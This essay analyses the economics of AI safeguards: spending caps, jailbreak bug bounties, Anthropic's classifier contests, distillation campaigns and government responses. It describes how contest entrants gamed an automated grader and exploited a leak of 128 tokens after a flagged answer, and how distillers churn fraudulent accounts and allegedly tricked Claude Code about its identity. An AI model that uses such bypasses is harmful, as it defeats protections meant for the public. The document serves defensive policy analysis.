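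Spending alerts may come too late. In *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a developer reports that an €80 spending alert arrived a few hours late. The bill had reached about €28,000 by the time the developer reacted, and delayed charges raised it to more than €54,000. Google refused to reduce it because the queries had come from the developer's own project.

A spending cap stops the service automatically when spending reaches a set limit. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says customers can set a monthly cap for each project, but the cap works with a delay of about ten minutes, and customers pay for anything spent in the meantime. At the average rate of the $82,314 theft, ten minutes would have cost $286, so with a $500 cap the business would have lost about $800. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below what they can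 afford.

The service then stays off until the owner lifts the cap or the next budget period begins, usually on the first of the month, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. This makes it cheaper to shut down a chatbot. If the furniture shop has a $500 cap and no other defences, about 8,700 messages, costing the sender around 43 cents, would use it up. If the chatbot brings in $200 of profit a day and the attack comes on the second of the month, leaving the cap in place could cost the shop more than $5,000, but lifting it would let the attacker start again.

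Smaller caps shorten the interruption. If the shop's own software enforced a daily cap of $17, the chatbot would be available again each day. An attacker could use up that allowance with about 300 messages, but would have to send them again every day to keep the chatbot offline. A per-visitor limit would leave more of the allowance for real customers, at least until the attacker rented more addresses.

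## How should a reported jailbreak be priced?

A provider that runs a bug bounty pays outsiders only if they break something. It learns of a flaw that its own staff would have needed more time or money to find. It also learns something about how hard such flaws are to find, which matters a great deal for jailbreaks because fixing one seldom fixes them all.

### What the reward has to cover

Someone who hunts for money will take part only if

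**reward ≥ hours × wage / chance of being paid**

A bounty hunter's chance of being paid is lower than the chance of finding a jailbreak, because many programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw and the company decides whether a report qualifies. Suppose a hunter whose time is worth $50 an hour plans to search for 40 hours, with a 10 percent chance of finding a jailbreak. If they find one, they have an 80 percent chance of being first and a 70 percent chance that the company accepts the report. The chance of being paid is then 5.6 percent, so the reward has to be at least about $35,700 to justify $2,000 worth of work. If clear rules made acceptance certain, $25,000 would be enough.

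A bounty only has to attract the people who can find a jailbreak cheaply. The sum can be much smaller for an expert who is almost sure to succeed, such as the $350 of work it took to break the better-defended model that Davies described.

The reward also competes with whatever else the finder could do with the jailbreak. According to Gleave and co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, Anthropic has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher may sell to criminals. Independent brokers who buy and resell software flaws don't appear to publish prices for jailbreaks, so it's hard to say what a provider would have to outbid. The provider probably doesn't have to match the highest offer, because many finders wouldn't sell to a criminal at any price, and a buyer who has seen the prompt can use it without paying.

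For many jailbreakers, the alternative to reporting a finding privately is to post it on X and become known for it. A confidentiality agreement prevents this, so a company that requires one should expect to pay more.

### When nobody claims the reward

If a company offers $50,000 for a flaw and nobody claims it, presumably nobody who could have taken the offer expected to find one for less. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter argued in the early 2000s that companies could measure security by raising the reward until somebody claims it. An unclaimed reward is then a rough lower bound on the cost of breaking the system.

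The bound fails if the best attackers weren't allowed in, hadn't heard of the offer, didn't trust the company to pay or had a better use for the flaw. It also depends on the rules of the offer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten test questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several. The larger prize could have gone unclaimed even if an attacker could easily have got all ten answers by using several prompts.

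OpenAI has since doubled the top reward to $50,000, perhaps because nobody had claimed the old one or because it wanted more people to try. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't list its payouts on the programme's page and participants have to keep their findings secret. The public therefore learns very little about OpenAI's security from the reward, though OpenAI may still learn something.

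### Current programmes and prices

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only large providers that pay for jailbreaks, and both limit their top rewards to biology (Anthropic, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*; OpenAI, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Google and Microsoft pay for other flaws in their AI products, as does OpenAI under a separate programme (*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, 2026).

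| Programme | What counts | Maximum reward | Who may enter | Paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Model Safety | New universal jailbreaks in biology | $35,000 | Approved applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Not published |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 in cybersecurity | None | Anyone | Nothing |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $50,000 | Approved applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Not published |
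| OpenAI, Safety | Hijacked agents, leaked reasoning, ways around bans; no jailbreaks | Not given at launch | Open to the public | Not published |
| Google, AI products | Attacks on users' accounts and data, theft of model parameters; no jailbreaks | $30,000 | Open to the public | Over $430,000 by October 2025 |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws that affect other people; no harmful content | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Open to the public | Not published separately |

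Google's total comes from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and includes rewards from before the current programme began. The highest base reward is $20,000, but a bonus can raise it to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026) reports that Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 reports across all its products in the year to June 2026. That is an average of about $7,900 per report.

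Anthropic has raised its maximum bounty for a universal jailbreak from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in the programme described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and then to the current $35,000. It also gives participants free access to the guarded model, so taking part mainly requires time.

A finder whose jailbreak works on both Claude and ChatGPT might hope to collect $85,000, but Gleave and Barton-Cooper say it isn't clear that the confidentiality agreements allow anyone to report the same jailbreak to a second company. They also argue that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons. That seems too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form for universal biology jailbreaks. Their criticism fits xAI (now SpaceXAI) better. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed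 the company about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

### Two contests against Anthropic's classifiers

The best public data on what a bounty buys come from two contests that Anthropic ran with early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. The contests had different entrants, rules and results, though people often treat them as one.

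For the first, Anthropic chose 405 of 800 applicants, as Sharma and colleagues describe. About 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Participants had two months to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report, and participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

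None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had answers to more than five, and nobody got answers to more than six even across several reports.

The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The contest showed that strong protection was possible, but not that it was practical.

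Anthropic still paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes. In many of the best reports, participants had beaten the grader rather than the classifiers. Some softened the questions until they were barely harmful, and others submitted very long answers that gained points for their length. The researchers traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a setup mistake that let participants read up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Finding it was useful because the same mistake in a real product would have weakened a good classifier.

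The second contest was open to anyone and ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic used a newer system and eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. The same number of people passed the first question, so the participant count may leave out those who gave up before passing it.

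Nobody passed all eight levels of Anthropic's jailbreak challenge in the first five days. Four participants then did, including a team of two that used a universal jailbreak. Another participant's jailbreak was a borderline case of a universal one because it needed parts of an answer supplied in advance. Anthropic paid prizes for both jailbreaks and gave the other two finishers a total of $25,000.

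| | Invited programme | Public challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Highest reward offered | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |
| Pay per hour | $20 | $15 |
| Cost of the same hours at $50 | $236,000 | $185,000 |

Pay in the invited programme was probably between $13 and $29 an hour, based on Sharma and colleagues' 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours worked. They warn that their estimate of the hours relies on participants' self-reports and may be too high.

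On these figures, Anthropic got about $421,000 worth of work for $150,000. The typical participant earned even less than that ratio suggests, because four entries took all the money in the public challenge. Participants presumably also wanted to learn, to compete or to have Anthropic publish their names, as it did for the winners. A company can't count on these motives for long if it asks for the same work every month and forbids people to talk about it.

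### From hours to the cost of a break

The hours participants spent give a better lower bound on the cost of a universal jailbreak than the unclaimed $15,000 does. If the invited participants found universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, that rate is below one per 1,570 hours with 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three. At $50 an hour, a universal jailbreak of the prototype would cost at least $79,000 in labour on average, or at least $54,000 if the true number of hours was at the low end of the interval.

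The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, or $185,000 of labour at the same wage. With only one success, the average time per universal jailbreak is very uncertain and could plausibly be as low as 660 hours, or $33,000.

These are averages over everyone who took part, but an attacker would rather hire the winners. The two-person team had only seven days. Even if both had worked 12 hours a day, their time would have cost $8,400. That figure partly reflects luck, and nobody knew beforehand which of the 339 to hire. But the crowd's average is much too high an estimate for a criminal who does know a good jailbreaker.

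The contest also made the attackers' work easier in two ways. They learned at once from the automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker could often find out only by trying to follow the instructions. And Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to price than a software bug

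Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain that Google's programme excludes jailbreaks partly because fully fixing them may be impossible. Fixing an ordinary software bug usually removes it, but a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks. Most jailbreaks also affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm to other users hard to assess.

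The value of a jailbreak report depends heavily on how many other jailbreaks remain. With 63 working techniques in 1,000, as in FAR.AI's test of Grok, an attacker who tries them in random order needs 15.6 attempts on average. If the provider buys one jailbreak and blocks only that one, the average rises to 15.9, which barely slows the attacker. If the report lets the provider block 20 techniques that share an idea, the average rises to 22.8. If only one technique worked in the first place, blocking it leaves the attacker with none, so a report that would be nearly worthless for a weakly defended model can be very valuable for a well-defended one.

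Gleave and Barton-Cooper dispute Google's view that jailbreaks take too long to fix, because some methods can block a whole class of them from a few examples. If they are right, a provider should pay for a report according to how much it allows the provider to block. This approach would also help with duplicates, which Brown and Jaycox found hard to define. Two prompts with different wording would count as one discovery if the same fix stops both. However, the provider can apply this test only after making the fix, and finders would have to trust the provider's verdict.

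A jailbreak may also work only some of the time. Brown and Jaycox explain that when staff can't reproduce a report, they don't know whether it is wrong or whether the problem occurs once in a hundred attempts. For a short prompt, about 300 automated attempts would give a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred failure, and would cost around $4 at Fable 5.2's list price. Recreating the user's exact settings and earlier conversation is harder. In its Safety programme, OpenAI avoids some of these disputes by requiring attacks on agents to work at least half the time.

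A shared measure of severity would help set prices. Anthropic has drafted one for cybersecurity with five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, each several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily somebody can turn it into an attack and how easily criminals can find it. If a CJS-4 jailbreak earned $50,000 and the reward fell by a factor of four at each level down to CJS-1, the lower rewards would be $12,500, about $3,100 and about $780. CJS-0 would earn nothing.

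If the company used this scale as a price list, it would, other things equal, pay least for the jailbreaks that are most expensive to find. The scale gives its highest discoverability score to a jailbreak that anyone can find, because it is more dangerous, and a zero to one that took months of specialist work. To cover the finder's costs, a reward has to rise with the difficulty of the search as well as the danger.

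### Machine-written reports

In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, which considers how far the methods of software security suit jailbreaks. They supported bounties but warned that sorting and managing reports could be expensive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised companies to define the scope clearly, deal with weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They left open what incentives to offer and how to judge severity.

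The warning about expense soon proved right for software. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for OpenAI and others, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings (Computing, *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*). On 1 October, Google stopped taking reports of product flaws in its open-source software, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It pointed researchers to other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements.

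Reviewing reports can cost more than rewarding them, as it did for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. From 2019 to January 2026, curl's bounty program paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,150 each. By mid-2025, only about 5 percent of that year's reports described real flaws, and each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours to review, according to figures from curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, collected by CoClaw. At $50 an hour, each report cost $75 to $600 to review. With 20 reports for every real flaw, review cost $1,500 to $12,000 per flaw, which exceeds the average reward even at the low end.

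Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the bounty. LWN reports that he asked people reporting bugs to declare whether they had used AI, but reporters soon stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked only partly.

A refundable deposit might have worked better. A report with a 5 percent chance of earning $1,150 makes its sender $57.50 on average. If the sender also had to put down $61 and lost it when the report was invalid, that average would fall just below zero. A researcher with an even chance of being right would still expect to make about $545. Deposits would also discourage some honest people, especially those who are short of money or don't trust the company's judgement.

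Since then the reports have improved. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports identifying confirmed flaws had returned to 15 or 16 percent, although nearly every report showed signs of AI use. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were gambling on a payment, but AI tools also got better, and we can't separate the two effects from these figures. Curl still has many reports to handle. By May it was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted by Willison, 2026, in *The pressure*).

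Jailbreak reports should be cheaper to check than these, because the provider can run the reported prompt and have a model grade the results instead of having someone read through source code. Ten answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost 40 cents on Fable 5.2 at list price, plus a little for grading. The invited programme shows the weakness of this method. If a grader decides who gets $35,000, people will attack the grader, so the provider still needs experts to check the winning reports.

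Many valid reports would be more expensive. FAR.AI found its 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok for less than $4,000 in total. At Anthropic's maximum reward, the payments would have totaled $2.2 million. A provider with a model that weak shouldn't offer a large reward for each jailbreak. It could pay only for the first, as OpenAI did in 2025, but then whoever finds the second has no financial reason to report it. A smaller reward for each new class of jailbreak, with a limit on total spending, might work better until the safeguards improve.

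*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a 2026 paper on AI and software flaws, predicts that reward programmes will pay less for suspicions and more for checked findings that save the company work. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* already pays by report quality, offering $30,000 for a critical code injection flaw with a good report and $10,000 for one with a poor report.

### Bounties or automated testing

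The main argument against jailbreak bounties is that the same money buys far more automated attempts. Anthropic paid 18 cents per chat in the public challenge. At the prices used earlier, $55,000 would cover about 4 million short automated queries to Fable 5.2, including writing and judging them. That is 13 times as many attempts as the same money bought in the challenge. A provider would pay less than list price to query its own model.

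A provider can also rerun an automated test whenever its system changes. Bounty results apply to one version of a system, and a new model or classifier makes them out of date. The first stage of FAR.AI's test used 60,000 queries per model, which would cost about $830 on Fable 5.2 if the queries were short. Running it every week for a year would cost about $43,000, less than a single top reward from OpenAI. Longer prompts would cost more, but the provider would quickly notice if an update had reintroduced an old vulnerability.

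The case for bounties is that a million attempts may include very few distinct ideas. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,500 ready-made attacks, but Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that researchers have found one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Outsiders also test things that the company forgot to include in its own tests. An automated test of only Anthropic's prototype classifier would have missed the 128-token mistake, which was in the software around the classifier.

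The contrast has become less sharp because the hunters automate their work too. Some participants in Anthropic's invited programme used other language models to develop attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's successful searches were automatic, but people spent months working out how to run them. A $35,000 reward would pay for 700 hours of such research at $50 an hour, or about four months for one person. After that, the same method might find further jailbreaks for a few hundred dollars each, and the provider could run it without paying the finder again.

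It therefore makes sense for the provider to spend on automated tests first, so that it doesn't pay bounties for jailbreaks that a machine could have found for $58. When an outsider reports a new jailbreak, the provider can add it to the tests and try variations of it on every later model. If a $35,000 report improves the tests for 20 models, it costs $1,750 per model.

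## Do providers have reason to spend enough?

A provider pays for its own safeguards, but when they fail, much of the harm falls on other people. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, while the provider may lose a few customers or face a lawsuit. Economists call the provider's own loss the private cost, and the total loss to everyone, including the provider, the social cost. A provider that considers only its private cost will stop spending on safeguards when another dollar saves it less than a dollar, even if that dollar would save other people five dollars.

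Suppose a model without safeguards would cause $300 million of expected harm a year, each $10 million spent on safeguards halves that harm, and the provider bears a tenth of the harm that remains. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Spending | Expected harm | Cost to the provider | Cost to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 30 | 300 |
| 10 | 150 | 25 | 160 |
| 20 | 75 | 27.5 | 95 |
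| 30 | 37.5 | 33.8 | 67.5 |
| 40 | 18.8 | 41.9 | 58.8 |
| 50 | 9.4 | 50.9 | 59.4 |

The provider does best by spending $10 million, but the total cost is lowest when it spends $40 million. It would choose to spend $40 million on its own only if it bore at least 53 percent of the harm.

Nobody knows what share of the losses a provider bears, but it surely varies with the kind of campaign. A provider bears much of the loss when a rival copies its model, but probably very little when a jailbreak helps somebody attack a third party. It may even gain when a thief uses a customer's stolen key, because the customer owes it money for every token the thief uses.

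### Turning away paying customers

Providers lose revenue when they block distillers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up a meaningful amount by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from them. The company admitted that providers often have an incentive not to block distillers, since defence is expensive, distillers pay, and doing nothing is easier.

Anthropic probably gave up little for a company of its size. With exchanges like those assumed earlier for the February campaigns, a trillion tokens would bring in $5 million to $7 million at Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices and $13 million to $19 million at Fable 5.2's. Five trillion would bring in $25 million to $93 million. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's sales in July were running at $65 billion a year, so the loss would be at most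 about 0.14 percent of a year's revenue. The lost profit would be smaller still, because Anthropic can sell the same computing to someone else.

A provider can also make money in the long run by refusing to serve distillers. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have brought Anthropic about $546,000 if they were of medium length. If the resulting model took a thousandth of one percent of Anthropic's sales for a year, Anthropic would lose $650,000.

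Cloud companies have less reason than Anthropic to refuse distillers' money. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) report in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that over 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies presumably earn something on each token a distiller buys, and a copy of Claude would hurt them less than it would hurt Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them, so outsiders can't tell how strong this incentive is.

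### Reputation and lawsuits

Reputation should push providers to spend more, but only if people hear about failures and blame the right company. Confidentiality agreements keep many jailbreaks out of the news. Customers also notice immediately when a classifier wrongly blocks their work, but nobody notices the attacks it prevents. A provider that wants satisfied customers may therefore make its safeguards too weak.

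Lawsuits could make the provider pay for more of the harm. But a victim would have to show that answers from a particular model contributed to the attack, which may be impossible if the attacker used several models or is never caught. If courts could trace one case in five, the provider would expect to pay for at most a fifth of the harm. It also can't pay more than it owns, so a catastrophe with damages of ten times its assets would give it no more financial reason to spend on prevention than one with damages equal to its assets.

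### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments can do providers much more harm. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). The company took the models offline altogether, according to ABC News (2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*).

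The government probably issued the order because of a jailbreak, though the order apparently didn't say so. Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) reports that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. But *U.S. Orders Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (Eastman, 2026) quotes Anthropic's understanding that the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, apparently one that exposed minor software vulnerabilities. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) also mentions reports that officials had found ways around the safeguards. Anthropic complied but disputed the rationale.

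If a jailbreak was the reason, the failure was expensive. The models didn't return until 1 July, according to Lawfare, so Anthropic could not sell them for 19 days. Screening with the company's newest classifiers adds about 0.8 percent to the cost of computing, so a year of it would cost no more than three days of Fable's revenue. Anthropic may easily have lost more than three days of sales, though not the full 19, because many customers presumably switched to older Claude models.

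It's less clear that such orders encourage better safeguards. Fable 5 held up in FAR.AI's test a month later, while Grok and Gemini, which the order didn't cover, were cheap to break. The government may have been right to worry more about the more capable model. But if a provider expects to lose its best product over any jailbreak, however minor or hard to find, it has a strong reason to keep quiet about jailbreaks. It gains less from making them rarer, because a single remaining jailbreak could still get the product shut down.

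### When misuse moves to another model

Even a provider that spends heavily may prevent less harm than it would infer from its records. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists and other attackers who meet resistance from one model could look for another that will help.

Suppose two equally capable models, A and B, are the only ones available. Each year, 500 people try to misuse A and another 500 try to misuse B. A model without strong safeguards helps all of them, and one with strong safeguards blocks 90 percent. Everyone who is blocked tries the other model once.

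| Hardened models | Successes on A | Successes on B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| A only | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| B only | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Both | 95 | 95 | 190 |

If only A's provider hardens its model, it sees 450 fewer successes in its logs, but the total stays the same. If B's provider then hardens its model too, the total falls by 810. Suppose hardening costs each company $10 million and each success costs the public $50,000. Together they would spend $20 million to prevent $40.5 million of harm, but the first $10 million would prevent none of that harm by itself, so neither company has much reason to go first.

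Hardening one model helps more if some people give up or if the other model is less useful. Among people who start with the hardened model, the share of harm prevented is

**b × (1 − m × v)**

where b is the share of attempts the safeguards block, m is the share of blocked people who move to the other model, and v is how useful that model is compared with the hardened one. In the example, b is 0.9 while m and v are both 1, so the result is zero. If half of the blocked people gave up, hardening would prevent 45 percent of the harm. If they all moved but the other model was only a third as useful, it would prevent 60 percent.

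Safeguards on the most capable model are therefore worth having even when weaker models have none, but their value falls as the weaker models catch up. At v = 0.8, the same safeguards prevent only 18 percent of the harm. Distillation can speed up this decline by giving people an alternative with poor safeguards. Anthropic says that companies have released distilled models without proportionate protection, and gives Zhipu (Z.AI) as an example of one that copied American models' cybersecurity abilities.

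Distillers can also switch providers. 许 reports that Anthropic described its defences partly to show other companies that they work, since attackers can simply turn to a less protected model if other companies don't adopt them. Anthropic would still gain something from such a switch, because a distiller who has to learn from a weaker model gets worse training data, and Anthropic keeps more of its lead.

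### Sharing information between companies

In February, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, because no company could solve the problem alone. OpenAI also shared information after the July campaign.

Sharing information about bans can make campaigns more expensive without any provider doing much more screening. Suppose an attacker pays $30 for a verified identity and uses it to open accounts with three providers, or $10 per account. If a ban by one provider led the other two to close the attacker's accounts before they were used, the attacker would have paid $30 for a single working account. But an honest customer banned by one provider by mistake would lose access to all three.

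A company that investigates an account pool and shares its findings pays for the work, while its competitors get the results free. Sharing might also reveal the company's own weaknesses or its customers' data. Companies may therefore share most readily with those that give something back, which leaves out small providers with little to offer. Sharing makes defence cheaper for providers that already want to defend themselves, but gives little motive to those willing to sell to distillers. Cloud platforms are especially important to include, because a sharing group without them could miss much of the traffic to Claude.

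### The September advisory

The American government has tried to encourage this cooperation. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies claimed distillation had substantially shortened the companies' development times and cut their training costs.

Some of the accusations are specific. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, StepFun used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding of its Step 4, and Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. They also say MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

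The agencies recommend that providers detect campaigns, alter the answers they give suspected distillers and compare evidence with other companies, but there is no funding for this and no penalty for ignoring it. The recommendations may still have some effect, because a provider that bans a large customer can now point to official advice, and one that does nothing may find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the problem. A cloud company might care about that even if it has no lead of its own to protect.

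China's commerce ministry denied the accusations the next day and said that American companies' own reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to 金融界's *商务部新闻发言人就美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告答记者问* (2026). The ministry accused the agencies of tying the interests of a few companies to national security and of supporting unfair terms of use, such as broad regional restrictions. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the advisory unfounded accusations and smears.

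The complaint about double standards has some merit, but the two cases differ because some Chinese companies permit distillation, while Anthropic forbids it for competing models. Using thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around such terms is deceptive, even if it is fair to question whether a company should be able to impose them.

According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry also promised countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of distillation, but offered to discuss the matter in the two governments' planned dialogue on AI. The threat could discourage American companies that do a lot of business in China from helping with an investigation, though Anthropic has less to lose there.

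### Sanctions on distillers

The White House had already in April accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the administration planned to share information about such campaigns with American AI companies and help them coordinate, and was exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Chinese commerce ministry complained in September that the administration and Congress had repeatedly threatened sanctions.

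Even a small chance of sanctions could matter more than the price of tokens. If MiniMax had faced a 2 percent chance of losing $50 million in business, its expected cost would have risen by $1 million, to nearly three times the medium estimate of what it paid for Claude's answers. Doubling the price of tokens would have added only $546,000, or less if MiniMax bought from resellers.

Sanctions also avoid the weakest-provider problem. A company that copies a poorly defended American model would face the same penalty as one that copies Claude. However, the government has to identify the company behind the accounts, which is difficult when several distillers use the same reseller. An advisory that lists models released after the alleged copying gives little reason to be confident that the government can do this. Sanctions might also have little effect on a company that has few foreign customers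 and already can't buy American chips. They would do nothing about jailbreak hunters whom nobody can identify.

Government penalties for distillers might lead providers to invest more in attribution, because evidence against a distiller would be more valuable if the government could act on it. Providers might also spend less on prevention if they expected the government to punish distillers for them.

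### A minimum standard for safeguards

The FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a proposal Timm and colleagues published with their July test results, deals more directly with the weakest provider. To meet it, a provider must use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of a set of common jailbreaks reliably gets dangerous help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The first version covers 67 techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

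The standard is deliberately low. Timm and colleagues say that providers can meet it with publicly described defences that several competitors already use. They recommend independent filters for questions and answers, along with monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal activations, so that one defence can catch what another misses. Meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure. The standard excludes attacks that adapt to the target's replies, such as the UK AI Security Institute's, and FAR.AI intends to revise it as attacks and defences change.

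The standard is voluntary, so it works mainly through reputation. A public ranking lets business customers, insurers and governments see which provider has weaker safeguards, and they could refuse to buy from one that fails the standard. In the example with two models, this pressure would fall on B's provider after A's provider had hardened its model, which is when spending does the most good. It would also reassure A's provider that its competitor might soon follow.

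A pass mark gives providers no reason to do better than the minimum. They may also train their models to resist the 67 listed techniques and neglect others, though revisions and secret test cases would make this harder. A government could make the standard compulsory, which would stop a careless provider from undercutting a careful one. A compulsory standard still wouldn't help much with open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall them.

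### Protection from attacks or from competition?

Providers have an interest in calling a competitor's behaviour an attack. The accusations support Anthropic's case for export controls. Anthropic also filed to sell shares to the public two weeks after it announced its success against distillers, and investors would like to hear that a company's products are hard to copy.

American AI companies also face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over their own training data, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. When Anthropic made its accusations in February, the headline of Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* included the joke "How the turn tables". In its share prospectus, Anthropic defends its own use of training data as fair use but warns investors that it could be liable for copyright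 infringement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026).

A provider can have reason to spend more on preventing distillation than is good for society, even while it spends too little on preventing jailbreaks. If a copied model takes $100 million of sales from Anthropic, society hasn't necessarily lost anything, because customers may have got a similar product for less. The Chinese commerce ministry makes the related point that distillation spreads the benefits of AI to developing countries.

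Anthropic replies that copied models are dangerous because they lack safeguards, especially if the copier releases the model openly. It can also point out that companies have less reason to develop new models if others can copy them cheaply. Both arguments are reasonable, but they don't justify every restriction. The danger depends on which abilities somebody copies and what safeguards the new model has. Someone who copies Claude's abilities in biology or hacking may create risks for everyone, while someone who only wants better customer service mostly creates a problem for Anthropic.

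The revenue Anthropic gave up by refusing distillers is weak evidence of its motives, because a company that cared only about profit would also have reason to refuse them. Spending to prevent jailbreaks that would mainly hurt strangers is better evidence, and Anthropic does some of that. Providers already have good commercial reasons to protect their models from copying, so government funding and legal pressure would probably achieve more against jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity.

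## Can defensive spending keep up as attacks get cheaper?

Suppose a provider spends the same amount on safeguards every year, while tokens get cheaper and AI takes over more of the work of attacking. The price of a successful attack could still rise or fall, because defensive methods improve too. The provider is keeping up if that price rises, but if it falls, the provider has to spend more each year to stay as hard to break as before.

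### A model of the race

The average cost of finding a jailbreak is c / p, where c is the cost of an attempt and p is its chance of success. If attempts become ten times cheaper, the provider has to cut the success rate tenfold to keep that average the same. At one cent per attempt and one success in a thousand, a jailbreak costs $10 on average. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, it costs $1, and the provider has to cut the success rate to one in ten thousand to bring it back to $10.

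Accounts don't automatically get cheaper when tokens do. If b is the average cost of the accounts an attacker loses per attempt, then

**price of a success = (c + b) / p**

If a provider flags half of all attempts and bans each $1 account after five flags, an account lasts about ten attempts, so b is 10 cents per attempt. The jailbreak in the example then costs $110. Because $100 of that goes to accounts, a tenfold fall in the price of computing lowers the total only to $101. Bans therefore protect a provider from cheaper computing in a way that classifiers alone can't, at least until attackers find a cheaper way to get accounts.

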